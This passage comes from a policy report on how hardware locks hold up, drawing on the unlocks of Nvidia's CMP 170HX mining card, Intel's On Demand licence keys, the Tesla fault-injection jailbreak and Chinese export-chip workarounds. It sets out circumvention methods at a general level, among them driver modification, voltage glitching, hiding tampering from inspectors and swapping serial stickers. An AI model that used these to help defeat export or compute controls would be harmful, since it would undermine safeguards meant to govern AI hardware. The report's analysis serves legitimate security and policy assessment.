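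Xing then ran a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to fit in 8 GB. Xing estimated an unrestricted card's speed by scaling down the A100's measured results in proportion to the number of active blocks or memory speed. Even with the workaround, the mining card processed prompts at 14–45% of the expected rate. Xing suspected that the tensor cores used by the A100, which are specialised for AI arithmetic, were inaccessible on the mining card. The card generated answers, a task that depends mostly on memory speed, at 39–78% of the expected rate.

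The card was slow but usable for small models. Memory capacity was the harder limit. According to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026), when compressed to four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up at least 4 GB, one with 70 billion takes 35 GB and one with 120 billion takes 60 GB. Rewriting the arithmetic could not have made either of the larger two fit on this card.

The third restriction was the mining card's connection. Xing and TechPowerUp both list four lanes of PCI Express, the standard link between a card and its computer, instead of the usual sixteen, but they disagree on the speed. Xing lists an early version of the standard, which would carry about 1 GB per second, roughly a thirtieth of what an A100 gets. TechPowerUp lists a faster version.

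In May 2025, Xing considered altering Nvidia's driver to recover the rest, but called this legally risky and technically demanding, and warned that some restrictions might be in firmware on the GPU itself. By then, more than three and a half years after launch, the public had a partial workaround for one kind of arithmetic and none for the missing memory.

### August 2026: a program restores the memory

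Owners became able to unlock the card's memory in the summer of 2026. On 8 August, *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (MPAK, 2026), published on the Russian site iXBT, reported that the unlock had raised the card's price about tenfold. Ten days later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that 8 GB cards went up to 64 GB and 10 GB cards to 40 GB.

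The program, written by Amogh Munikote, alters Nvidia's Linux driver. It needs no soldering, and the owner can reverse it. It also lifts the limit on arithmetic. Popular AI reports that the card reaches 50.1 TFLOPS at half precision after the software unlock, almost exactly what 70 unrestricted blocks should deliver.

Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia had disabled the extra memory through firmware. But if a modified driver on the owner's computer could restore it, at least part of the lock relied on software the owner controlled, as did the lock on sharing a card between virtual machines. In principle, the program worked on every 8 GB card, which made it a class break.

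The software did not recover all of the card's disabled hardware. The 8 GB card has five 16 GB stacks, so 64 GB is the capacity of four of them. Apparently the software could make full use of the stacks that were already active but could not turn on the fifth. The number of active processor blocks stayed at 70.

Early reports overstated what the 10 GB version could do. MPAK's article mentioned up to 80 GB, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* gave the same maximum for some 10 GB cards. According to Popular AI, these cards could be made to report 80 GB, but programs hung or produced errors when they tried to use more than about 40 GB. A buyer who paid extra for the version with more advertised memory therefore ended up with less usable memory. Digital Citizen suggested that Nvidia might have disabled some memory stacks because they failed its quality tests, and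 that 32 or 40 GB was a more realistic expectation for many cards of either version.

Even 64 GB was twice the memory of a GeForce RTX 5090, one of Nvidia's best gaming cards. One owner's post on Nvidia's forum, *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, described a plan to combine eight of the mining cards with four of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop AI computers to run very large language models.

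### November 2026: changing the permanent settings

On 10 November an engineer who goes by Kate published a way to recover most of what was left. She used fault injection, disturbing the chip's power supply so that the chip would accept changes to settings the factory had locked. The circuit board she built for this cost about $8–10 (Leong 2026, *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*).

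According to Popular AI, the chip's fuses record which parts are disabled and whether that list can still be changed. The attack bypassed the second setting, so Kate could re-enable the disabled parts by adding new permanent records, without reversing any fuses. The lock's security therefore depended on the circuit that controls who can add records.

Kate examined ten of the 8 GB cards. Nine had all 80 GB working, which she checked by writing and reading data across the whole memory and by running AI software. The tenth had 64 GB, which is what one faulty stack would produce, so the physical attack gave its owner no more memory than the free program. Between 120 and 126 of the 128 processor blocks worked, more than the 108 in an A100. Because the sample is small, the result is statistically consistent with a true rate of full 80 GB memory anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

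It is unclear from these results why Nvidia sold such chips as mining cards. Tom's Hardware describes them as defective or low-grade dies that had not met the A100's standard. If so, most of Kate's sample must have fallen short on something other than the number of working parts, such as power consumption or long-term stability. To meet demand from miners, Nvidia may also have cut down good dies, as AMD probably did with its Phenom II processors. Ernicke concludes that one can't tell from the tests how much was due to defects and how much to product strategy.

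Headlines about the November unlock focused on speed. In Kate's test of half-precision arithmetic, the modified card reached 85.9 TFLOPS against 72.5 for a retail A100, a lead of 18%. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, points out that the claim that the card beats an A100 is based on this one benchmark. Part of the lead also seems to come from a weak A100 result. Xing gives both cards the same peak clock speed, at which each block should contribute about 0.72 TFLOPS. An A100's 108 blocks should then reach about 78 TFLOPS, which would reduce the modified card's lead to about 10%, roughly what its extra blocks would add.

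The benchmark also left out things that matter in AI work. Popular AI notes that it did not test the tensor cores or the speed of running a language model. The 80 GB A100 can move 1,935 GB per second to and from its memory, while the mining card as sold could move 1,493. How fast a model writes its answer depends mostly on this rate, so the A100 could well be faster in use.

Unlike the software unlock, Kate's method is risky, because its changes are permanent and a mistake can ruin the card. It requires soldering and, by her account, between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts per card. Other people could still repeat it. Five days after she published, a hobbyist reported reaching 80 GB and 126 blocks after nearly 15 hours of work, with help from AI coding tools. Later in November, according to Popular AI, other owners reported successes and failures.

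### What the lock was worth

Resale prices give a rough estimate of the lock's value, because the silicon in these cards did not change between 2021 and 2026. *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500* (Tyson, 2021) records an early listing, and Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* gives the latest price. All the figures are asking prices or journalists' estimates, not recorded sales.

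| When | Price of a CMP 170HX | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2021, at launch | $4,299 | TechPowerUp |
| October 2021 | $4,500 | Tyson |
| After Ethereum mining ended | $400–500, in China | OSnews |
| 2026, before the software unlock | $100–200 | Digital Citizen |
| August 2026, in a headline about the unlock | $250 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026, after the software unlock | $1,200–2,000 in some listings | Digital Citizen |
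| November 2026 | $2,500 | Tom's Hardware |

The $250 figure appeared ten days after MPAK reported the tenfold rise, so it is probably the price from shortly before the rise. A general memory shortage, which Tom's Hardware gives as a reason people were hacking old mining cards, may explain part of the increase, but it would not by itself multiply the price of an 8 GB card by ten within weeks. Most of the increase, roughly $1,000 to $1,900 per card, was probably the value of what Nvidia had disabled.

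Nvidia reported about $550 million in sales of all its mining cards over four quarters. Xing estimated that between 12,000 and 37,000 of the cards sold were CMP 170HXs, depending on how that revenue divided between models. If all of them still worked, the software unlock would have raised their combined value by an estimated $12 million to $70 million. The program was free, so the gain went to whoever owned the cards. Anyone who had found the weakness first could have kept it secret and bought cards at $150.

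Tom's Hardware's November headline also compared the $2,500 mining card with a $20,000 A100 with the same 80 GB of memory. At those prices, a buyer could ruin seven mining cards for each one that worked and still pay no more than the price of an A100. This large price gap has persisted, which suggests that many A100 buyers do not see the mining card as a substitute. Some will want a warranty and a supported product, for the same reasons that kept large companies from running GeForce cards in virtual machines.

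The restriction on the card's connections has held up best. Popular AI reports that even after the memory is unlocked, bringing the mining card's link to the computer up to the A100's speed, or getting Nvidia's direct link between GPUs to work, can take extra work on the circuit board and extra software. Digital Citizen considers such changes unsuitable for most buyers. A slow link matters little for a model that fits on one card, once the model has loaded. But it severely limits the training of large models, in which hundreds of chips or more have to exchange results constantly. A government concerned mainly about large training runs would therefore care more about this limit than about the memory limit. The connection limit may have lasted better partly because it depends on the board as well as the chip, so no single change inside the chip can remove it.

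### Five years without a serious attack

The software unlock came just under five years after the card went on sale, and the full unlock came five years and two months after. Both came well after the three-year life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI accelerator. Taken alone, these figures make the lock look strong.

But few people had a reason to attack the lock. Until September 2022 the cards' owners wanted to mine, and the lock did not prevent that. After that the card was cheap surplus, and 8 GB cards for running small AI models were easy to find. Once AI users wanted more memory than they could afford, the fused settings lasted about three months after the first reports of the software unlock. Xing's study shows that some people were interested earlier, so the lock did hold for a while against people with modest means, but no attacker with a large budget is publicly known to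 have tried to break it.

In November 2026, five years after its launch, the card's price was also nearly 60% of its launch price. If an old accelerator can still be worth that much, three years is too short a target for how long an AI control should last, because many of the chips would still be useful to a smuggler when the control was broken.

Finding the breaks apparently took little money. Munikote and Kate both worked in public with no reported laboratory backing, and Kate's main piece of equipment cost about as much as lunch. No source gives the hours either of them spent. Skill was the scarce input, but it seems to be getting less scarce, since the hobbyist who repeated Kate's work with AI tools did so in 15 hours.

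The software unlock cost almost nothing per additional card. Kate's method must be repeated on each chip, but it is also cheap. If a card needed a full day of unattended attempts on average, a workshop with a hundred boards, costing about $1,000 altogether, could convert ten thousand cards in a little over three months, which is most of the lowest estimate of how many exist. Soldering labour and ruined cards would cost far more than the boards. Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale would not hold in this case.

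Nvidia has no known fix for cards already sold. It could write future drivers that refuse to work with modified cards, but owners could keep their current drivers, and the program already depends on particular driver versions. New settings burned into the chip will stay there regardless of the driver. Nvidia does not appear to have commented on either unlock. It no longer sells the card, and the A100 is several generations old, so the lost sales may not justify the effort. The owner who wrote about the cards on Nvidia's forum was unsure whether the subject was allowed, but had seen no rule against it and had seen others discuss it there.

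Munikote stopped working on the program in late November, but others had copies and kept working on it. Anyone interested can take over maintaining an unlock.

An owner could hide the driver change from an inspector by restoring the original driver before a visit, which would leave no sign on the card that it had ever offered 64 GB. But Kate's method leaves solder marks and a permanent record in the chip. An inspector who knew that a card had left the factory with 70 active blocks and found 126 would have proof of tampering, but would have to test the card on a trusted computer, since the owner's driver could report a false number.

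The mining lock had also become an unintended export barrier. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had barred it from exporting A100s to China. By then it had been selling the same silicon in mining cards for almost a year, and OSnews later found those cards selling in China for a tenth of their original price. This mattered little while the lock held. When it broke, an unknown number of chips with most of an A100's abilities were already in China, where changing the export rules could not affect them. Nvidia has since cut down other chips specifically to satisfy those rules, and a lock that failed on those chips would have the same effect on a larger scale.

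Kate tested only the CMP 170HX, so her results are no evidence that her method would work on any other chip. They do change how much protection a fuse can be assumed to give. The limits that AMD and Intel burned into their later chips had seemed safe, but few owners had much reason to attack them. AI controls would also rely on fuses, so their designers would have to protect the circuit that writes to the fuses as carefully as the fuses themselves, and test it against an attacker with physical access to the chip.

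## Features sold by licence key: Intel processors and Tesla cars

Intel and Tesla have sold products with working parts switched off and then charged customers to switch them on, whereas Nvidia never offered to restore the missing memory of the CMP 170HX at any price. A lock that customers can pay to open is harder to design than a permanent one, because it has to open for paying customers and stay shut for everyone else. A government that required operating licences for AI chips would face the same problem.

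### A $50 upgrade for a $99 processor

In September 2010 Intel began a trial of paid upgrades with a budget processor, the Pentium G6951. It supplied the chip to a limited number of computer makers in the US, Canada, the Netherlands and Spain, according to The Register (2010). Buyers of these computers could pay $50 for a code and enter it in an Intel program. According to TechPowerUp, Intel's activation server checked the code, and the processor then gained a fourth megabyte of cache and Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once. In eWeek's *Intel to Pilot Chip Upgrade Program*, Intel officials described the service as a way to upgrade a PC without hiring a professional.

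The processor alone cost $99, so the $50 upgrade was poor value for anyone who wanted the extra speed from the start. WikiChip's *Intel Upgrade Service* cites PC Perspective's point that a Core i3 cost only $15 more. The service made more sense for a company that wanted to speed up many installed PCs without opening them. In 2011 Intel extended it to three more low-end processors, again at $50 (Engadget). Intel doesn't seem to have extended the service further or published how the chip enforced the limit.

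### One licence for one processor

In February 2022 an Intel engineer offered Linux developers a driver for a scheme called Software Defined Silicon (Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*). Intel later renamed it On Demand and used it on two generations of Xeon server processors. Customers could pay to turn on accelerators, which are circuits for particular jobs such as compressing or encrypting data. They could pay once for permanent use or pay according to how much they used the feature. Intel updated the driver in Linux 6.2 to support the second option.

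Intel gives each of these processors its own identification number. In Lenovo's procedure (*Using Intel on Demand*, 2024), a customer who has bought a feature enters this number on Lenovo's website, which produces an activation key for that processor alone. The key is a small signed file that lists the processor's number and the features to enable. The owner loads the file into memory inside the processor, which checks the signature using a public key it received earlier. If the signature is valid, the processor changes its configuration, and the feature works after a full restart, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2022).

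Copying the file to a second processor doesn't work because the number in the file doesn't match that processor's, and Lenovo lists an error message for this case. Editing the number invalidates the file's signature. Nvidia's signed graphics-card firmware apparently wasn't tied to individual cards in this way.

The processor also limits failed attempts between restarts. In the format Intel (2022) published, this limit can be at most seven. Nobody could guess a signature this strong anyway, so the limit is probably meant to slow down an attacker who feeds the processor malformed files to find a bug.

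Intel describes the key stored in the processor as the computer maker's, which suggests that server makers could sign licences themselves under Intel's authority. Letting them sign makes sales easier, but each extra signer has a secret to guard and is another target for theft or bribery.

With On Demand, the processor also kept a record of its licences and, for metered features, a count of their use. If another computer sent it a challenge, it could reply with a signed fingerprint of both records, so a remote party could check them without trusting the owner's software. A commercial server processor therefore already combined licensing, metering and attestation, three of the functions that designers want in AI chips.

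But On Demand only added features to a processor that worked without them. An owner who ignored the scheme lost nothing they had paid for, and Intel's published licence format has no expiry date. The meter's master counter records how long the processor has been powered on, not the date. An operating licence could run for a fixed number of powered-on hours, but a chip that a smuggler stored unpowered for a year would use none of them.

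Tying a licence to one chip creates a problem when the chip fails. Lenovo lets a customer move features from a defective processor to its replacement by entering the numbers of both processors, and then issues a new key. Anyone issuing licences for AI chips would receive similar requests, and would want proof that the old chip was out of use before licensing its replacement.

### The end of On Demand

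Intel archived the public code repository for On Demand on 10 November 2025 (TechSpot) and removed most of the documents about the scheme from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* expresses doubt that On Demand ever took off. Customers objected to paying again for circuits already in processors they had bought. Intel left the scheme out of its next generation, the Xeon 6. TechRadar attributes the closure to customers' refusal to pay.

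Customers had accepted a similar arrangement on machines they leased rather than owned. A reader in LWN's *Comments on "Thoughts on software-defined silicon"* (2022) recalled an employer that leased an IBM mainframe decades earlier. The employer could get more memory by paying a higher monthly fee, and somebody would then move a jumper on the hardware. The reader compared this to renting a cloud server. A company that leases out a machine can also inspect it and take it back, so it depends less on the lock.

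Neither Intel scheme has a well-known break. The reports of On Demand's closure mention none. In *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, Killian hoped that somebody would find a "jailbreak" before Intel stopped supporting the service, which suggests that Killian knew of none.

### Heated seats in a Tesla

Tesla sells cars with hardware that owners can pay to activate later. In 2023, prices ran from $300 for heated rear seats and a heated steering wheel on some Model 3s to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unpatchable AMD Chip Flaw Unlocks Paid Tesla Feature Upgrades*. For $2,000, owners of one Model Y version could cut its 0–60 mph time from 4.8 to 4.2 seconds.

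In August 2023, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) showed in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* that they had turned on the seat heaters without paying. Three of the four researchers were at the Technical University of Berlin. They attacked the computer behind the car's touchscreen, which has an AMD processor and starts through a chain of trust, as a games console does. The chain begins in a small security processor on the AMD chip, whose boot ROM checks AMD's key before it loads anything else. The researchers got past this check by injecting faults through the chip's power supply, and could then run their own software on the computer.

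Tesla had protected this computer well against ordinary bugs. In 2014 its cars had hard-coded passwords and no code signing, but by 2023 Tesla signed both the firmware and the operating system. Researchers had found programming errors in AMD's start-up code in 2019 and 2020, and Tesla's processor had the fixes for both, even though the second error was in the boot ROM. Fault injection still worked, and Werling and colleagues concluded that software could not fix the weakness.

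The attack required physical access to the car's computer, a soldering iron and about $100 worth of electronics (Toulas, *Tesla infotainment jailbreak unlocks paid features, extracts secrets*, 2023). The researchers' slides don't include how long it takes per car. According to the slides, the attack has to be repeated whenever the computer starts, although the changed seat-heater setting survives a restart. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (2023), Black Hat's summary of the talk, had described changes that survive restarts and updates, which suggests a more lasting break than the slides do.

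The researchers also unlocked fewer paid features than some news reports claimed. A separate controller, the gateway, stores the list of each car's features. It accepted unsigned requests from the touchscreen computer to change some settings, but required Tesla's signature to change others. In the version the researchers tested, the seat heater setting needed no signature. Tesla told them it had begun requiring one with software release 2022.44, before they reported the attack to the company in 2023. Toulas quotes Werling as saying that, with the newer software, an attacker would need another flaw, in the gateway itself, to turn on any locked feature. Werling also said that reports of the attack unlocking Full Self-Driving were false.

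The comparison is useful because the same researchers attacked signed and unsigned settings in the same car. They had complete control of the touchscreen computer but still could not change the signed settings, because a different chip, the gateway, checked the signatures. An AI chip that checked licences on a separate security processor would have the same protection if an attacker broke into its main processor. But the researchers did not report a serious attempt to break into the gateway, so its resistance to physical attack remains unknown.

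The Berlin researchers did extract the car's credentials, including the key it uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The key was in the AMD processor's firmware TPM, a program that stores secrets and releases them only under set conditions. The same group's *faulTPM* (2023) had already shown that fault injection could recover a secret unique to each AMD processor, which exposed everything the TPM protected. With a car's key, somebody could move its identity to another computer without Tesla's help. That could let a written-off car back onto Tesla's charging network, but it would also help an independent mechanic replace a broken computer. Lenovo's customers have less need for such an attack because Lenovo reissues their licences.

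According to Werling and colleagues, Tesla was "relieved" that a single successful fault did not give lasting control, but it did not comment on the stolen credentials. Werling told Toulas that extracting the key still worked on Tesla's latest software.

AMD had known about the underlying weakness since 2021, when the group published *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, which describes an attack on the feature that protects cloud customers' data on AMD servers. AMD replied that the attack mattered little in practice because it required physical access to the server, but the researchers disagreed (TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*). A car's owner always has physical access to the car, as Werling pointed out in InsideEVs' *Hackers Jailbreak Tesla Model 3, Unlock Free Heated Rear Seats* ("we're actually the insider, we own the car").

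In 2023 AMD rated the weakness as high severity on three generations of processors. Its bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, says that an attacker needs specialised hardware, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit* puts the parts for the TPM attack at about $200. An AMD notice reproduced in Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* says that researchers later reported similar attacks on the Ryzen 8600G, from the following generation. That chip went on sale in early 2024, more than two years after AMD first heard of the problem. A firm that learns of a physical weakness may therefore keep selling vulnerable chips for years.

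### How much an unbroken lock proves

Intel's schemes may have survived because they were well designed, because few people used them, or because breaking them was worth little. Their survival is stronger evidence of good design if somebody would probably have broken a weak lock and made the result public. If the chance of that was 10%, and a sound lock and a weak one seemed equally likely beforehand, the absence of a public break would raise the probability that the lock was sound only from 50% to 53%. If the chance was 90%, the probability would rise to 91%.

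The chance was probably low for the 2010 scheme, mainly because it had few users. The small reward doesn't fully explain the lack of reports, because enthusiasts had unlocked the Phenom II X3 for a gain of only about $55. But AMD sold those processors to people who built their own PCs, whereas Intel sold the G6951 inside finished computers, to buyers who were less likely to experiment.

On Demand had a stronger design than anything Intel disclosed in 2010, and its customers had even less reason to attack it. Companies that run servers usually obey licence terms, as they did with Nvidia's virtual-machine locks. They could also do without the accelerators, which mostly take over work that the processor's cores could do more slowly. Many may never have had to decide whether to pay. One LWN reader, who had worked for a hardware company that sold features by signed certificate, recalled that the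 firms building its parts into their products always negotiated to have the features included, so end users installed hardly any certificates.

Sales figures would help to separate these explanations, but Intel does not seem to have published how many locked processors or licences it sold. If it sold many of both, owners wanted the features, and the lack of a break would be stronger evidence that the lock was secure. Few licences relative to processors would mean that hardly anyone wanted the features.

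Better evidence would come from skilled people who tried to break the lock and failed, as Anderson's group did with the IBM 4758's hardware. Researchers have published fault attacks on SGX, a security feature of Intel processors, so some people have the skills. They seem to have left On Demand alone, probably because breaking an accelerator licence would endanger nobody's data and make a less interesting paper. Some may also have tried and failed without reporting it, since security researchers rarely publish their failures.

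The second-hand market may test Intel's lock. As companies retire these Xeons, more will reach hobbyists, and if Intel stops issuing licences, the new owners will have no lawful way to turn the features on. The memory lock on the CMP 170HX lasted only until AI users wanted the memory badly enough. If the Xeons' accelerators ever became as desirable and Intel's lock still held, that would be much better evidence of sound design than the lack of a known break so far.

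A government could get such evidence sooner by paying for it. Before relying on the lock, it could give sample chips to several independent laboratories to test, or offer a large reward to anyone who broke the lock. The reward would have to reflect what a smuggler stood to gain. Rohlf, who mentions Intel's products as a forerunner of licences on AI chips, expects an adversary to spend far more on defeating such a control than anyone spends on unlocking an iPhone. If a $10,000 reward went unclaimed, that would be weak evidence that a licence could protect thousands of chips worth $30,000 each.

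## Chips cut down for export, and the workshops that rebuild cards

The Chinese companies that buy Nvidia's export chips want the missing performance much more than Intel's customers wanted its locked accelerators, which most of them could do without. Since 2022 Nvidia has sold these companies reduced versions of chips that US law stops them from buying. So far they seem to have found extra computing power mainly by means other than unlocking the reduced chips. Firms in China add memory to gaming cards and repair banned data-centre chips, smugglers bring in full chips, and cloud companies abroad rent them out.

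### What Nvidia took away

The US rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with a 600 GB per second connection to other chips, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia responded with the A800, whose connection it lists at 400 GB per second, against 600 for the A100. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* rates the two chips as roughly equal in arithmetic performance. Nvidia then cut the H100's connection speed by about half to make the H800, and declined to disclose the exact differences (Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*).

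ChinaTalk considers both chips barely weaker than the originals. In October 2023 the US government restricted them too, with much stricter limits on arithmetic power. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had very fast memory but about 15% of the arithmetic power of the full-strength H200 from the same period. The new rules also covered the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, so Nvidia made a Chinese version, the RTX 4090D, which Notebookcheck describes as slightly slimmed down.

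| Reduced chip | Full product | What Nvidia cut | How Nvidia cut it | Bought by Chinese customers (ChinaTalk's estimates) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | A100 | Connection speed, by a third | In hardware, according to Nvidia | 121,000 |
| H800 | H100 | Connection speed, by about half | Not disclosed | 116,000 |
| H20 | H200 | Arithmetic, by about 85% | Unclear | 1.5 million |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | A little performance | Unclear | No estimate |

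In AI Business's *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800's hardware kept it within the limit and that it "cannot be programmed to exceed it". That description rules out a simple driver setting, but it could fit a fuse, a missing connection or signed firmware. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that the lock resembled the mining limiter, which Nvidia had also promised nobody could hack. Nvidia had more reason to make the A800's lock secure, because a failure could have put the company in breach of export law.

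No English-language report appears to describe anyone restoring the connection speed of an A800 or H800. It is less clear whether anyone has tried to restore an H20 or an RTX 4090D. A Chinese company that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity could prompt the US government to cut off its supply.

### Workshops that double a card's memory

Around the time of the export ban, Chinese factories began taking RTX 4090s apart and rebuilding them as cards for AI servers. One factory had received pallets of them before the ban took effect, and many others were starting up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. The card's price in China rose above $2,700.

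Workshops later started doubling the card's memory from 24 to 48 GB. They move the processor to a new circuit board with memory chips on both sides. By the time a Russian YouTuber took one apart, these cards were becoming common in China (Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*). Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes a technician who did the work with a $142 ready-made board and cooler and free memory chips from dead cards. The job required specialised soldering skills and high-end tools.

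The technician also needed firmware that would recognise the extra memory, and used a leaked, modified version. Its origin is unclear, but cards of this generation normally run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so it may have started as an unreleased Nvidia version. If so, one leak would have been enough for every workshop, much like the RTX 3060 driver that Nvidia released by accident.

Buyers pay for this work because Nvidia charges much more for the same amount of memory. A 48 GB RTX 4090D cost about $2,500 in China, against $7,000 for Nvidia's own 48 GB workstation card (TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*). The $4,500 difference is about thirty times the price of the kit, although the rebuilder also has to buy the original card. A 48 GB version of the full RTX 4090 sold for $3,400 (TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for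 $3400*).

The trade has since spread to other cards. RTX 4080s with 32 GB appeared in China's second-hand market in 2026 and, according to TweakTown, no longer looked like one-off repair jobs. A Japanese repair shop charges $25 per added gigabyte and doubled the memory of an RTX 2080 Ti for $282 (Tom's Hardware's *Japanese repair shop sells GDDR6 VRAM upgrades for $25 per GB*). Some offers may not be genuine. Gerke questioned the price and specifications of a 96 GB RTX 5090 that appeared on Alibaba for under $4,000 (*RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*).

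These workshops add memory that Nvidia never fitted, so strictly speaking they are not unlocking anything. Owners of the CMP 170HX mining card, by contrast, recovered memory that was already there. Sellers still offered the rebuilt RTX 4090Ds under that name, which suggests that the reduced processor was unchanged. For running large models, doubling the memory was much more useful than recovering a little computing speed would have been.

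But the rebuilders show that delicate work on each card can be a normal business. If defeating a lock required soldering on every chip, there would already be people who do such work for a living.

### Repairing banned data-centre chips

Chinese firms do similar work on more expensive hardware. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen firms repairing Nvidia data-centre chips in China, mostly H100s that the US had never allowed to be sold there (BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025)). One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It was soon repairing up to 500 a month, and had a test room for 256 servers that simulated its customers' data centres. Another, which used to rent out GPUs, could repair up to 200 a month.

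The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) per chip, and the other charged about 10% of the chip's original price. Both firms diagnosed faults in circuit boards and memory, replaced broken parts and tested the software. People in the industry say an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so the work should increase as smuggled chips age.

A dozen firms with paying customers are evidence against Nvidia's claim to Reuters that using restricted products without its support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". Large companies elsewhere avoided unsupported ways of running GeForce cards because they feared losing Nvidia's help. Owners of smuggled chips in China have already lost that help, since Nvidia can't legally repair restricted products there, so they would not give up a warranty by having a workshop remove an on-chip control.

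The repair trade would also make tamper evidence harder to interpret. An honest owner's chip might carry solder marks from a legitimate repair, so an inspector who found such marks would need the chip's repair history to tell whether they were suspicious.

### Smuggling, renting and making do

Several groups have tried to estimate how many banned chips reach China. Most count in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak arithmetic speed relative to an H100. CNAS (2025) estimated the number for 2024, and the most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers the period to the end of 2025.

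| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The rough agreement between these figures is weaker support than it looks, because the later two build on the first. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* compares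 the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 with the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded.

Some of the known smuggling schemes were large and fairly simple. US prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026)). According to the indictment, the smugglers shipped the real servers and then showed inspectors dummies. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a recording of a broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before another inspection. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. Moving stickers is much cheaper than attacking a chip, which is one reason for the interest in location verification.

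Smuggled chips cost more, but well-funded buyers could still afford them. Epoch AI estimates that they resold for up to twice what the server maker charged. In one deal, a broker sold 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each.

ChinaTalk estimated that renting supplied even more computing power than smuggling. It put the amount Chinese firms could use in data centres abroad at about a million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and called this its most uncertain figure. Its median estimates for the other sources were about 904,000 for Chinese-made chips and 460,000 for lawful imports. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent.

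Chinese companies could also rent chips legally. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). That is $80,000 per chip, more than smuggled B200s cost, but the deal covered supported hardware in a working data centre and carried no risk of prosecution.

Chinese developers have also found ways to use fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's cheap and competitive model to better memory management and synthetic data.

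### Whether the locks were worth attacking

Owners of A800s and H800s had little reason to attack the lock. Restoring the full speed of the connection between chips would have helped only with training runs spread over many chips, and anyone who wanted a faster connection could buy a smuggled H100.

The H20 is different. Traders told Reuters in July 2025 that a server with eight H20s cost more than a million yuan (about $17,400 per chip) and one with eight smuggled B200s more than three million (about $52,000 per chip). ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H20 as 0.15. An H100's worth of computing power therefore cost roughly $21,000 in smuggled B200s and $116,000 in H20s.

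Even if someone had found a way to restore an H20 to the full arithmetic speed of an H200, which is about the same as an H100's, someone about to buy chips would have preferred an unlocked H20 to a smuggled B200 only if the unlock cost less than about $3,500 per chip, not much more than a repair. Smuggling was nearly as cheap as a perfect unlock and did not depend on anyone finding one.

Someone who already owned H20s would have gained much more. Unlocking each chip would have added arithmetic performance that cost about $18,000 on the black market. Across the 1.5 million H20s in China, the gain would have been about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. That would have been worth over $26 billion at black-market prices, though so much new supply would have lowered them. A company with even 10,000 of the chips could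 have gained about $180 million, far more than unlocking any console or mining card offered.

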